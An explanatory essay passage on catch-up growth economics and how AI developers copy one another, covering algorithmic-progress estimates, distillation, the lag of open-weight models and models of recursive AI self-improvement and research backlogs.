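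Economists disagree about how much of this growth came from better technique. In Benhabib and Spiegel's data, Taiwan, Singapore, South Korea, Hong Kong and Thailand had some of the fastest TFP growth in the world. But Young (1995), in *The Tyranny of Numbers*, estimated that TFP grew only 1.7% a year in South Korea between 1966 and 1990, and 0.2% in Singapore. Much of the difference comes from how they measured labour. Benhabib and Spiegel used the whole population, so their TFP estimates rose when more people took jobs. In Singapore, the share of people in work rose from 27% to 51% over Young's period. Young counted the extra workers and their better education as inputs.

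Even if Young is right, copying may have mattered a great deal. Much of the investment went into machines that embodied foreign techniques, and few firms would have bought the machines without those techniques. Growth accounting counts all of the resulting growth as coming from capital. But if Young is right, a country cannot repeat East Asian growth by copying alone. It would also need the saving, schooling and extra workers that went with it.

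Most of these governments also favoured large established firms with protection or cheap credit. *Distance to frontier, selection, and economic growth* (Acemoglu, Aghion and Zilibotti, 2006) explains how this could help at first and hurt later. In its model, firms both adopt techniques from the world frontier and innovate, and finding highly skilled managers and firms matters more for innovation than for adoption. A country far from the frontier can therefore do well with an "investment-based strategy", which keeps existing firms and managers in place and gets them to invest as much as possible. Near the frontier, keeping mediocre managers does more to slow growth, because growth there depends more on innovation.

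Some invented numbers show how a country gets stuck. Let a be the country's productivity as a fraction of the frontier's, and suppose the frontier grows 2%. If the country protects established firms, it grows at 1.5%/a, all from copying. If it allows open competition, copying contributes only 1%/a, because firms invest less, but innovation by better-run firms adds one percentage point.

| Share of frontier productivity | Growth with protection | Growth with competition |
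|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.5% | 6.0% |
| 50% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 75% | 2.0% | 2.3% |
| 100% | 1.5% | 2.0% |

The country should switch when it reaches half of the frontier. If it doesn't, it stops catching up at 75% of the frontier, while a country that switches eventually reaches 100%. The government may not notice at the halfway point that its policy has become a handicap, because there is no sudden change. Growth has been falling for years under the old policy and would also have fallen under the new one.

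Politics makes the switch harder. The protected firms have grown rich by then, and Acemoglu and colleagues show that a country is more likely to get trapped if those firms can bribe politicians to keep the policy. A country can also switch too soon, so the model doesn't imply that subsidies and limits on competition are always a mistake. But it is hard to tell whether a real country has reached the halfway point, and a government that wants to protect its friends can always claim that it hasn't.

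Zilibotti's *Growing and Slowing Down Like China* applies the model to China. He credits the reforms of the 1980s and 1990s with encouraging investment, moving resources to better uses and bringing in technology from abroad. He thinks the 2008 stimulus package probably prolonged investment-driven growth beyond what was good for the country.

The assumption that adoption takes little skill is a weak point in this account. In *Catch me if you learn*, Cerina and Manca cite evidence that university education pays off more in low- and middle-income countries than in rich ones. That would be surprising if poorer countries could rely on unskilled workers to grow by copying.

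### Firms that learn from better firms

The models above treat a country as a single producer. More recent ones include many firms or people of differing productivity, who improve by learning from each other. In Robert Lucas's 2009 version, two producers meet at random and both leave with the higher of their two productivities. In Lucas and Moll (2014), people choose how to divide their time between producing and looking for someone more productive to learn from. In Perla and Tonetti (2014), firms search for more productive firms to imitate.

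In these models, growth can continue forever without any invention, but only if the initial distribution of productivity has no upper bound. *Innovation and Imitation* (Benhabib, Brunet and Hager, 2020) emphasises this condition.

Copying only moves firms to productivity levels that other firms have already reached. Suppose the best baker in the world makes 100 loaves an hour. If bakers only copy one another, nobody will ever make 101. The average can rise towards 100, but its growth rate must fall to zero as it gets there. Searching harder or meeting more people gets the bakers to 100 sooner but doesn't raise the limit.

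If the spread of productivity has no upper bound, there are firms above every level, however high. Suppose that the lowest productivity is 1, the share of firms above any level x is 1 ÷ x², and each firm meets another at a rate of 4% a year. A quarter of firms are then above 2, 1% are above 10, and one in a million is above 1,000. Firms above some very high level are rare, so nearly every firm they meet is less productive and learns from them, and their number grows by about 4% a year. Because the share falls with the square of the level, the productivity needed to be in any small top share, such as the top one in a million, rises half as fast, at 2% a year. As other firms learn from the leaders, growth across the economy settles at 2%. It continues indefinitely because above every group of leaders there is a smaller group that is more productive by the same proportion.

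Steady growth requires that productivity has no upper bound and that extremely productive firms are not too rare. The 1 ÷ x² example meets both conditions. If the share of firms instead halved with each additional unit of productivity, there would still be no upper bound, but the same meetings would add only a fixed amount to productivity each year, so the percentage growth rate would fall towards zero.

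Taken literally, the condition means that every technique anyone will ever use is already in use somewhere on the first day. In 1750, for example, some firm would already have been running a modern chip factory, and another firm a better one. This requires infinitely many firms, but a real economy has a best firm. If that firm is four times as productive as the average, copying can raise the average at most fourfold, which is about 70 years of growth at 2% a year. Benhabib, Brunet and Hager cite evidence that the productivity spread within an industry is quite narrow, and suggest that firms far below the frontier rarely survive the competition.

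The endless supply of better firms in these models could be defended as a convenient stand-in for a steady trickle of inventions. That is reasonable for studying how techniques spread, but it means the models can't show that growth is possible without inventions, because their starting assumptions already include them. *The Growth Dynamics of Innovation, Diffusion, and the Technology Frontier* (Benhabib, Perla and Tonetti, 2016) states that growth cannot continue forever without new ideas if the frontier is finite.

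Innovation removes the condition because it moves the upper bound. Benhabib, Brunet and Hager show this with a model of firms on a ladder. Each period, a fixed fraction of the firms on every rung innovate and climb one rung. Firms left on the lowest rung either copy a firm higher up or, with some probability, jump to a new top rung. The whole group climbs one rung a period, and the best firm is never more than a fixed number of rungs above the worst.

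The mix of copying and leapfrogging affects how firms are spread across the rungs. With ten rungs, if 10% of the firms that leave the bottom leapfrog and the rest copy, about 24% of all firms are on the lowest rung and 2.4% on the highest. If 99% leapfrog, the firms are spread almost evenly. If nobody leapfrogs, the leading group gets smaller every period. Copiers can't replace the leaders who drop back, because firms can't copy their way to a rung that nobody has reached yet.

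Unlike firms in the ladder model, those in *Reconciling Models of Diffusion and Innovation* (Benhabib, Perla and Tonetti, 2021) can choose to innovate, adopt or carry on with what they have. Innovation widens the spread of productivity across firms, while adoption narrows it. *Mean-Field Games versus Exogenous Strategies for Cooperative Economic Growth* (Hongler, Gallay and Hashemi, 2018) summarises König, Lorenz and Zilibotti (2016) as finding that leaders tend to do their own research because they have few firms left to learn from, while laggards find it cheaper to imitate.

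Copying can produce growth even when the innovations are random. Suppose a hundred bakers each make a random change to their recipe, and half of them gain 10% while the other half lose 10%. Without copying, average output stays the same. If the losers copy the winners, everyone gains 10%, and they can do it again next year. Hongler and colleagues describe imitation as a filter that keeps the good results of risky attempts and drops the bad ones. Copying adds a lot to growth here, and it may be most of what the bakers consciously do, but it only works because somebody keeps trying things nobody has tried before, even if by accident.

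### How copying can lead to innovation

Copying is also a way to learn. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) used the title term for a firm's ability to recognise useful outside knowledge, take it in and apply it. They argued that this ability depends mostly on what the firm already knows about related things. A firm's own research therefore produces discoveries and makes the firm better at using other people's. This helps to explain why Mansfield and his colleagues found imitation so expensive.

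The skills used in copying can also help with invention. An engineer who takes a competitor's engine apart, works out why each part is there and gets a copy to run has learned much of what she needs to design a new one. Hyundai began in 1968 by assembling a Ford model, the Cortina, and by 1991 it was building an engine of its own design. South Korea now spends about 5% of its output on research and development, a larger share than the United States does.

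It is hard to say how much of this is due to copying. Countries that copy well usually also have good schools, which would help them innovate anyway. In Benhabib and Spiegel's equation, education raises both the speed of catch-up and the follower's own innovation, so the two would rise together even if neither caused the other. Copying also does not always lead to innovation, since many firms assembled foreign cars for decades without ever designing an engine.

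If copying does turn followers into innovators, more researchers will work at the frontier. In Jones's model, a one-off increase in researchers raises the level of income per person but not its long-run growth rate. Growth would speed up permanently only if the number of researchers also began to grow faster.

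## How fast do AI developers copy one another, and does copying keep them level?

AI developers copy one another in months, whereas countries took an average of 45 years to adopt a new technology in Comin and Hobijn's data. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, typically match what the best closed models could do less than a year before. Matching an existing system is easier than building a better one, and progress at matching can be many times faster, so fast copying doesn't show that AI methods in general improve very fast.

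### Catching up and moving the frontier

Catch-up algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a capability that some earlier system already had. Anyone with good data can measure it by finding the first model to reach a certain score and then checking how little compute a later model needs to match it. Frontier algorithmic progress is the improvement that better methods bring to the most capable systems. It is harder to measure because nobody trains a model of today's size with three-year-old methods for comparison.

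Suppose a leading developer trains a model on 1,000 units of compute. A year later a smaller company matches it with 50 units, so catch-up progress was 20-fold. The leader has by then trained a new model on 5,000 units, using methods twice as efficient as last year's, so frontier progress was twofold. The smaller company made the larger gain in efficiency because it knew the goal was reachable, could read about some of the leader's methods and could train on the leader's outputs. Small models also take less compute to train, so it could try many versions.

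In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) found a similar contrast among 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They compared scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. The compute behind the top-scoring model rose about 5,000-fold, enough to explain all of the improvement in the top score. Methods that spread across the industry made training only 7.5 times as efficient. Yet the compute needed to reach a modest fixed score fell 50-fold among ten major developers, and about 8,000-fold when the sample included smaller developers.

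Mertens and colleagues also found that some developers got up to 61 times as much out of their compute as others. Microsoft ranked as the most efficient. It is known for its small Phi models, which it trained largely on text written by other models, so some of its efficiency may have come from another company's work.

### What the estimates measure

The most widely used estimate comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues, who studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), they found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months (95% interval: 4.5 to 14.3 months), which means efficiency rose a little under threefold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the matching range as about two- to sixfold a year.

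This estimate covers only the history of pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out post-training, the later stage in which developers train the model on tasks and feedback. It is also less certain than the original interval suggests. In *The Least Understood Driver of AI* (2026), a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, Ho updates the data and gives an interval of 1.5- to 64-fold.

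In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) measured catch-up directly and got much larger numbers. He used models from 2023 to 2025 and their scores on an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each of a dozen score levels, he drew a line through the models that had reached it with less training compute than any before them. The median slope was a 16-fold fall in compute per year. An average using his own subjective weights gave about 60-fold, which means the compute needed halves every two months.

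As a check, he compared two models from the Chinese developer Qwen. The later model came out seven and a half months after the earlier one, beat it on the benchmarks and used about a tenth of the training compute. That works out to about a 40-fold reduction in training compute per year.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, objected that the result depended on Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model. Their developers were widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods with huge amounts of compute, which would make the models easy to catch up with. Scher reran the analysis without them, and the average fell from about 60-fold to 44-fold while the median stayed at 16-fold. Shah accepted that he had been wrong, but still thought the average had fallen a lot for dropping what was in effect one model.

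His other objections are stronger. The slopes at individual score levels ranged from about twofold to 30,000-fold a year, and some alternative versions of the analysis gave far more extreme results. A method this sensitive can't support a precise number. Shah also expected it to exaggerate progress. Later developers may have tuned their models for the benchmarks, and some benchmark questions leak into the training data. Many later models are also "reasoning" models, which do better partly because they use more compute on each answer, and training compute doesn't include that.

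Scher also doubted his own figures. He expected 20-fold catch-up progress over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold. As a test case, he chose a DeepSeek model that had scored 65.9 on the index in September 2025 after about 3.8 × 10^24 training operations. He predicted that a year later some model would reach 65 with about 1.9 × 10^23 operations. Shah guessed 3 × 10^23, a 13-fold reduction. Their forecasts were similar, and they disagreed more about how much the method had shown. Shah agreed that threefold a year was too low for catch-up.

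In his review, Ho estimates that efficiency grows tenfold a year across all of training, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold, but he treats this as a rough guess. One reason is that Parker Whitfill has criticized an assumption in Ho's own work, that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Without that assumption, the estimated growth could be as much as nine times slower. Another reason is that tenfold growth a year would make DeepSeek-V3 a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, and Ho finds it hard to see how changes in model design could explain that.

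### Gains that appear only at large scale

The 2024 estimate implies that language models became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the inventions responsible. They undid one improvement at a time in a small Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most improvements raised efficiency less than twofold. All of them together, including the switch from an older design called the LSTM, raised it 7.9-fold. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7-fold, so the improvements' effects partly overlap.

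Training models of different sizes revealed much of the missing gain. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from about 8-fold to 29-fold within the experiments, and reached 352-fold when extrapolated to the training runs of 2023. In 2022, developers adopted a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text, which contributed a further factor of 3.7. The other changes contributed a factor of 2.6. Together, these multiply to roughly 3,400-fold, or 2.1-fold a year.

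If this is right, a developer that adopts the Transformer can record algorithmic progress for years afterwards just by buying more chips. The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the advantage of a newer type of Transformer over the LSTM grows 63% a year as training runs get bigger, while its advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at a factor of two, which counts as zero annual progress.

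Copying can only partly keep developers level, because some ideas are more useful to developers with more computing power. Any company can use the Transformer, but one with a small data centre gets less from it than one with a large data centre.

However, the largest models in the experiments had only 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and Ho describes the jump to the largest training runs as "heroically extrapolating" over five orders of magnitude. He accepts that scale matters but thinks better data also explain much of the gains. In the year before he wrote, for example, AI capabilities improved without much growth in training compute.

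The estimates differ so much partly because they measure different things:

| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly gain in efficiency | Stated range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | about 3× | 1.5–64× (95%, updated data) |
| Scher | Cheapest model at a fixed score, 2023–2025 | 16× (median) to 60× (average) | 2–200× (80%, for his 20× forecast) |
| Ho's review | All training, as a personal judgement | about 10× | 2–50× (80%) |
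| Gundlach and colleagues | Known inventions, extrapolated to large scale | 2.1× | under 10× in total for the changes tested at small scale |

None of these is a clean measure of the frontier. The first and last come closest and are also the lowest. Scher's figures are the relevant ones for estimating how soon a rival will reproduce today's best model. But putting 60-fold a year into a model of self-improvement would treat the followers' speed as if it were the leader's.

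### How distillation works

One reason followers are so fast is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The stronger model is called the teacher and the weaker one the student. The developer collects a large set of questions, such as maths problems or programming tasks, and the teacher answers them, usually writing out its reasoning. The developer throws away answers that are wrong or badly written and trains the student on the rest, adjusting its parameters to make it more likely to write what the teacher wrote. In a stricter version, the student also learns the probability the teacher assigned to every other possible next word. Competitors usually can't do this, because they see only the text the teacher writes.

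Distillation takes little compute because the student model learns from solutions its teacher has already worked out. A model that learns to solve hard problems by trial and error may fail hundreds of times before it finds an answer. An early distilled model, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute.

The usual figures overstate the saving because they count only the student's compute. If a teacher took 1,000 units of compute to train and the student took 30, the recorded figure is 30, even though the student couldn't exist without the teacher. That is the right number for a company catching up, but it is far too low as an estimate of how little compute the world could have used to reach that capability for the first time.

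Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), another essay by Ho, reports what happened when DeepSeek used its reasoning model R1 to teach Qwen2.5 models of various sizes. AIME and MATH test mathematics, and GPQA tests graduate-level science. Sizes are the number of parameters active at a time.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
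| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter student is less than 5 points behind its teacher on MATH but more than 22 points behind on GPQA. The smallest student still solves most of the MATH problems, but on GPQA it scores only a little above the 25% expected from guessing. The students had learned some mathematics and science before they were trained on R1's outputs, so their scores in the table don't come entirely from R1.

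A student model can learn its teacher's way of working through a problem, especially on the kinds of question in the training set. The student has less room for facts, and OpenAI's "mini" models often do worse than their full-size versions on tasks that need a lot of knowledge. Skills that the training questions didn't cover may not transfer at all, so distilled models tend to look better on benchmarks than in use. The student's developer also doesn't get the teacher's training methods, and needs its own practice tasks and large-scale training by trial and error to go further.

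Distillation may also explain why AI keeps getting cheaper to use. Gundlach and others estimated in a separate paper that the price of a given level of performance fell about threefold a year, excluding the effects of competition and cheaper hardware. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, argues that distillation accounts for most of this fall. He thinks the core learning methods have improved less than tenfold since 2018, apart from the Transformer and the 2022 correction, though he says he is no expert on the subject.

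A commenter replied that distillation should cut prices only once. Small models suddenly get better when developers first discover it, but after that they should improve only as fast as the large ones. Byrnes answered that this is enough for prices to keep falling. If a better teacher makes a better student of the same size, then next year's teacher can produce a smaller student as good as this year's, so a buyer who needs only this year's quality pays less each year. The commenter largely accepted this for students of a fixed size. But the price cuts then depend on teachers improving. If the best models stopped improving, distillation would stop lowering prices once developers had made the best students they could from the last teacher.

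### How far behind are the followers?

Open-weight models are a convenient test of how quickly developers catch up, because most of their developers have less compute than the leaders and many have been accused of copying. Anthropic, for example, has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026, on an index that combines many benchmarks. The figure was about three months in October 2025.

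The lag is longer on some tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026, when the leading open model was GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. On a test of assembling IKEA furniture from photographs, the lag was about seven months. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on those with public questions but eight to ten months on those with private ones. The private benchmarks are probably the better guide, because a developer can't train on questions it has never seen.

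The estimated lag on Epoch's index depends on whether one compares dates or scores, because scores jump when new models are released. Comparing dates gives a lag of four months, which corresponded to an average gap of 8 points. At the frontier's recent pace of about 15 points a year, a rise of 8 points would take more than six months.

SemiAnalysis, a research firm, describes a cycle in which a leading developer finds a new approach, such as reasoning, and jumps ahead. Others then work out what it did, reproduce it and close the gap until the next jump. R1 fits this pattern. It came out within months of OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, and may have used about a tenth of the training compute. If SemiAnalysis is right, estimates of the lag will be too low just before a jump and too high just after one.

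scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, separates two kinds of lag that people often confuse. The backward-looking lag is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. The forward-looking lag is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present position. They are equal if both keep moving at the same steady pace. But if the follower has been relying on distillation and the leader stops selling access to its best models, the backward-looking lag could still be four months while the forward-looking one stretches to a year.

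### Can copying make up for less compute?

In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Ho considers three ways a poorer developer might make up for a tenfold disadvantage: inventing better methods, reproducing the leaders' methods, and distilling the leaders' models. To close the gap, a method has to help the poorer developer more than the richer one.

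Invention doesn't obviously keep developers level. A shortage of chips gives researchers a reason to look for efficient methods, and DeepSeek found several. But testing a new method takes compute, especially if its benefits appear only at large scale. Richer companies can also pay researchers more. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for differences in prices.

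Reproducing known methods is quicker than discovering them, but it still takes work. A small academic team nearly matched AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which they wouldn't need to do if they could just copy existing methods. This fits the finding by Mansfield and his colleagues that copying is costly. The leading developers also read their rivals' papers and copy from them.

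Distillation favors followers the most of the three, because the leader has no better model to learn from. Ho guesses that it narrows a tenfold compute gap several-fold without closing it. He admits that the evidence is thin. The compute savings can be much bigger for a narrow skill such as school mathematics. But distillation only brings a follower closer to its teacher. To overtake it, the follower needs its own ideas or more chips.

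### Would a self-improving developer pull away?

So far, people have done most of the research, and developers have stayed within months of each other. That could change if the leading developer's AI systems began to speed up its research. Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute that became MIRI, argued about this on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in late 2008.

Hanson expected the gains to spread, as they had with farming and industry. Neither left one village or factory in charge of the world, because other people copied the methods or traded for the products. He also thought that a capable AI would need a huge number of separate tools and a great deal of knowledge, more than one team could produce. A team that bought and sold these parts would beat a team that made everything itself, just as a carmaker does better to buy its screws than to make them. AI developers would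 therefore have reason to adopt common standards, which make copying even easier.

Yudkowsky replied that an AI rewriting itself would be improving its own thinking, and that an AI of a different design might be unable to use those improvements. Unlike a firm with a better product, the first AI wouldn't have to sell or publish them. Because each improvement would help it find the next, it might be far ahead before anyone had copied the first one. He pointed out that our ancestors' better brains never spread to chimpanzees.

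The evidence since then favours Hanson's view that improvements can pass between AI systems. Nearly every developer uses some form of Transformer, and DeepSeek was able to improve Qwen's models just by training them on answers written by R1. But this kind of copying, called distillation, requires access to the stronger model. A developer could prevent it by keeping its best model for internal research, though some ideas would still leak through departing staff and gossip. Yudkowsky's argument about speed remains open, because no developer has yet improved too fast for its rivals to react.

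In the research equation, whether a leader's efficiency advantage grows depends on r, the returns to research. If two developers have the same fixed stock of chips and no contact with each other, and one starts a year later, the second repeats the first one's history and stays exactly a year behind. In the earlier example with r = 1.2, the leader is twice as efficient as the follower after one year and nearly eight times as efficient after ten. With r = 0.8, the advantage shrinks from twofold to about 1.5-fold over the same period. A head start therefore grows by itself only if the feedback loop is strong enough to sustain an acceleration.

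How much copying helps the follower depends on whether copying has a top speed. Suppose the leader's effective compute grows tenfold a year and the follower is four months behind, so the leader has about 2.2 times as much. The leader then speeds up to 1,000-fold growth a year. The table shows what happens under each of the two catch-up rules for countries, with the speed of copying set to produce the four-month lag at the start.

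| | Before the leader speeds up | After, if a bigger gap always speeds up copying | After, if copying has a top speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's yearly growth | 10-fold | 1,000-fold | 1,000-fold |
| Leader's advantage | 2.2-fold | settles at 4.5-fold | eventually grows about 14-fold a year |
| Follower's lag | 4 months | settles at 2.6 months | keeps growing |

If copying has no top speed, the lag shortens while the leader's advantage doubles, so a shrinking lag in months doesn't prove that the followers are gaining. If copying has a top speed, here about 73-fold a year, the follower can no longer keep up with the leader. Both rules fit the present four-month lag equally well, so we can't tell from today's data which would apply.

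Both calculations assume the follower gets no better at copying. But AI systems that are good at research would probably also be good at working out how a rival's model was made. A follower with a nearly equal model, or with paid access to the leader's, could copy faster as the leader sped up. The follower is most at risk of falling behind if the leader keeps its strongest systems inside the company and also has most of the chips. Ho thinks running more copies of the best AI could widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stayed the same.

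### Developers that speed one another up

Copying can also affect how fast the whole group moves. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, borrows an idea from the study of epidemics, where a disease spreads if each patient infects more than one other person on average. His reproduction number for AI research is

R = χ × a ÷ σ

Here a is how much a small gain in AI capability raises the productivity of later research, and χ (chi) is the share of that benefit that survives testing and reaches the next system. σ (sigma) is how quickly further progress gets harder. Each gain leads to a larger one in the next round of development if R is above 1, and the gains die away if it is below 1. The condition that R is above 1 is close to the one for self-sustaining acceleration, but it applies to the present moment and can stop holding as research gets harder.

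With several developers, a gain at one can help research at the others. Suppose each of three companies has an R of 0.6. An improvement worth 1 unit leads to 0.6 units in the next round, then 0.36, and the effect soon fades. If the companies share what they find, and each improvement also produces 0.25 units at each of the other two, the total in the next round is 0.6 + 0.25 + 0.25, or 1.1 units. The round after that produces 1.21 units, so the group sustains an acceleration that no member could sustain alone.

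Burtsev compares three hypothetical worlds. He places artificial general intelligence (AGI) at 50% of the maximum on his capability scale and superintelligence (ASI) at 80%. He set the base rate of progress so that AGI would arrive in 2050 if AI contributed nothing to research. Years in the table count from 2026.

| World | Research effort | Delay before a gain helps research | First AGI | First ASI | Years between |
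|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories | 1.0 | 0.3 years | 10.4 | 16.5 | 6.1 |
| Open sharing | 0.8 | 0.5 years | 9.8 | 12.6 | 2.8 |
| Rival blocs | 1.2 | 1.0 years | 9.0 | 13.4 | 4.4 |

The rival blocs reach AGI first because they put in the most effort. The open group reaches ASI first, even though it puts in the least effort and no member could sustain an acceleration alone. Among the closed laboratories, the leader starts exactly at R = 1 and the others gradually fall behind.

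Burtsev offers the dates as illustrations, not forecasts. Nobody has measured how strongly one developer's gains help another's research, and the open group does so well largely because he assumed its members share strongly. The benefit would be smaller if the companies were all working on the same problems, since a laboratory gains nothing from hearing about a technique it has already found. Sharing also wouldn't help a group in which nobody did new research. In the three-company example, the 0.25 units that each company gets from another's improvement are new improvements, which its own researchers or AI systems still have to find.

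## Can adopting known techniques take the place of new ideas?

A developer can gain a lot by adopting known techniques faster, but only until it uses everything that anyone knows. After that, further progress requires new ideas. The claim that imitation is enough can mean two different things. One is that AI could keep improving itself by applying techniques that people already know, which would make new ideas unnecessary. The other is that AI systems that only reproduce what human researchers do could find new ideas through the sheer quantity of their work, in which case new ideas would still be necessary but exceptional researchers would not.

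### The case for doing without new ideas

The claim about known techniques rests on four premises:

1. A technique raises efficiency by the same amount whether the developer invented it or read about it.
2. AI systems are good at finding known techniques, implementing them and tuning them.
3. Each gain in efficiency lets the same chips run more AI workers, who adopt the next technique sooner.
4. There is always another known technique to adopt.

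If all four premises are true, AI can go on improving itself without anyone having a new idea. Premise 1 is true, as the two bakers showed. Premise 2 is at least partly true already. Premise 3 holds as long as better algorithms also make AI cheaper to run. But premise 3 makes premise 4 harder to believe, because faster workers use up the stock of techniques sooner. The argument therefore depends on how large the stock is and what adds to it.

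### A model with two stocks

A small model shows what faster adoption can do. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate. Let F be the efficiency a developer would have if it used every technique that anyone knows, and let A be the efficiency it has with the techniques it actually uses. As in Nelson and Phelps's simpler model, A trails F by a fixed lag:

growth rate of F = c × (Z × A)^λ ÷ F^β

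A today = F one lag ago

Z is the number of chips. AI systems do the research with the techniques currently in use, so research effort depends on A. The difficulty of finding the next idea depends on everything already found, so F is in the denominator.

If F grows threefold a year and the lag is twelve months, A is a third of F. If AI systems then become good enough at reading and implementing papers to cut the lag to one month, A rises to 91% of F. That is 2.74 times its old level, close to the threefold increase that instant adoption would give, which is the most that cutting the lag can achieve.

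What happens next depends on r, the returns to research. In a weak loop with λ = 0.4 and β = 0.5, r is 0.8, and threefold growth requires the stock of chips to grow by about 32% a year. The table shows what happens after the lag falls.

| Years after the lag falls | Yearly growth of F | A, compared with no change in the lag |
|---|---|---|
| Just after | 5-fold | 2.7 times |
| 5 | 3.9-fold | 17 times |
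| 10 | 3.4-fold | 44 times |
| 20 | 3.1-fold | 100 times |
| Long run | 3-fold | 154 times |

The gain eventually reaches 154-fold, much more than 2.7-fold, because better AI speeds up research for a while and the extra discoveries make the AI better still. But growth then falls back to threefold a year, because the formula for steady growth doesn't include the lag. Faster adoption therefore has only a level effect. The final gain is 2.74 to the power 1 ÷ (1 − r), so it depends heavily on r. With r at a half, it would be 7.5-fold.

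For a strong loop on a fixed stock of chips, with λ = 0.6 and r = 1.2, the calculation is simplest if A is a constant share of F. If F starts at threefold growth, the model diverges after about nine years when A is a third of F, and after about five when A is 91% of F. Faster adoption brings the date forward a lot, but the model would have diverged anyway. With r at 0.8 and no new chips, it wouldn't diverge at any share.

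If the lag instead stays fixed in months, F never becomes infinite, because researchers can only use techniques that are at least one lag old. Growth still accelerates, and its rate eventually doubles about every 3.8 lags. That is every 3.8 years with a twelve-month lag and every 3.8 months with a one-month lag. Slow adoption can therefore hold back a strong loop, and AI that removes the delay could greatly speed up growth, but only if research keeps raising F.

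### How large is the backlog?

In the model, developers are a year behind what is known. The true backlog could be far larger, since researchers publish more ideas than anyone has time to try. If using all of it would bring a hundredfold gain in efficiency, it would last a little over four years at threefold growth a year, or two years at tenfold growth. A thousandfold gain would add only about two more years at the threefold rate, so even a huge backlog runs out fairly soon if nobody adds to it.

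The nanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, gives some idea of how much known techniques can help. Contestants try to train a small language model to a fixed standard, roughly that of GPT-2, in as little time as possible. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) reports that they have set 77 records since May 2024, cutting the time from 45 minutes to 1.4, a 32-fold improvement. Many of the records came from importing something that already existed. Bundling known techniques, including ReLU² and QK-norm, cut the time by 32%, using an existing tool called FlexAttention cut it by 30%, and upgrading to a newer version of PyTorch, the software library, cut it by 8%.

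Together, those three imported techniques gave about a 2.3-fold improvement, or roughly a quarter of the total progress measured in doublings. The full share from imported techniques must be larger, because these are only examples. So a backlog of known techniques can help a lot, at least for a hobby project that starts from plain code. A leading developer has probably adopted most of them already.

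Other records needed original research. Muon, a method for adjusting a model's parameters during training, came out of such research within the competition and cut the time by 21%. It has since become a widely known technique, and developers have used it for much larger models, including Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters.

The backlog argument also depends on counting untried ideas in papers as known techniques. A paper may report a 5% gain in a small model, but nobody knows whether the gain will hold in a large one, or alongside the other techniques a developer already uses. The improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested, for example, turned out to overlap. Finding out whether a gain holds is research, and it can take as much compute as testing an original idea. An AI system that sorted the good papers from the bad ones would be very useful, but it would also be adding to what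 people know.

AI systems already do a simple version of this sorting. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy had an agent, an AI system that works on a task by itself, try to improve the code for training a small language model. According to Cunningham and Shetty, it tried about 700 changes over two days and found about 20 that worked together, cutting the time needed to match GPT-2 by around 11%. Most were ordinary adjustments, such as different settings for the training method. One kind was hardly a technique at all, since it only changed the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training. But Karpathy had not found the adjustments himself, and he says they carried over to his main project, so some of them were modestly new.

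### Can recombination refill the stock?

Even if nobody invents a new basic technique, there may be endless ways to combine the existing ones. *Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998) builds a growth model on this idea. It compares research to an agricultural station that crosses existing plant varieties to get better ones, then crosses each successful new variety with the others.

*Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay on Weitzman's model and its successors, shows how quickly the number of ideas can grow when new ones come from combining pairs of existing ones. A set of 100 ideas contains 4,950 pairs. If 1% of pairs are good, testing them all yields 49 new ideas. The resulting 149 ideas make 6,076 untested pairs, which yield about 61 more. A few rounds later there are over 1.5 million untested pairs, and one round after that over 150 million.

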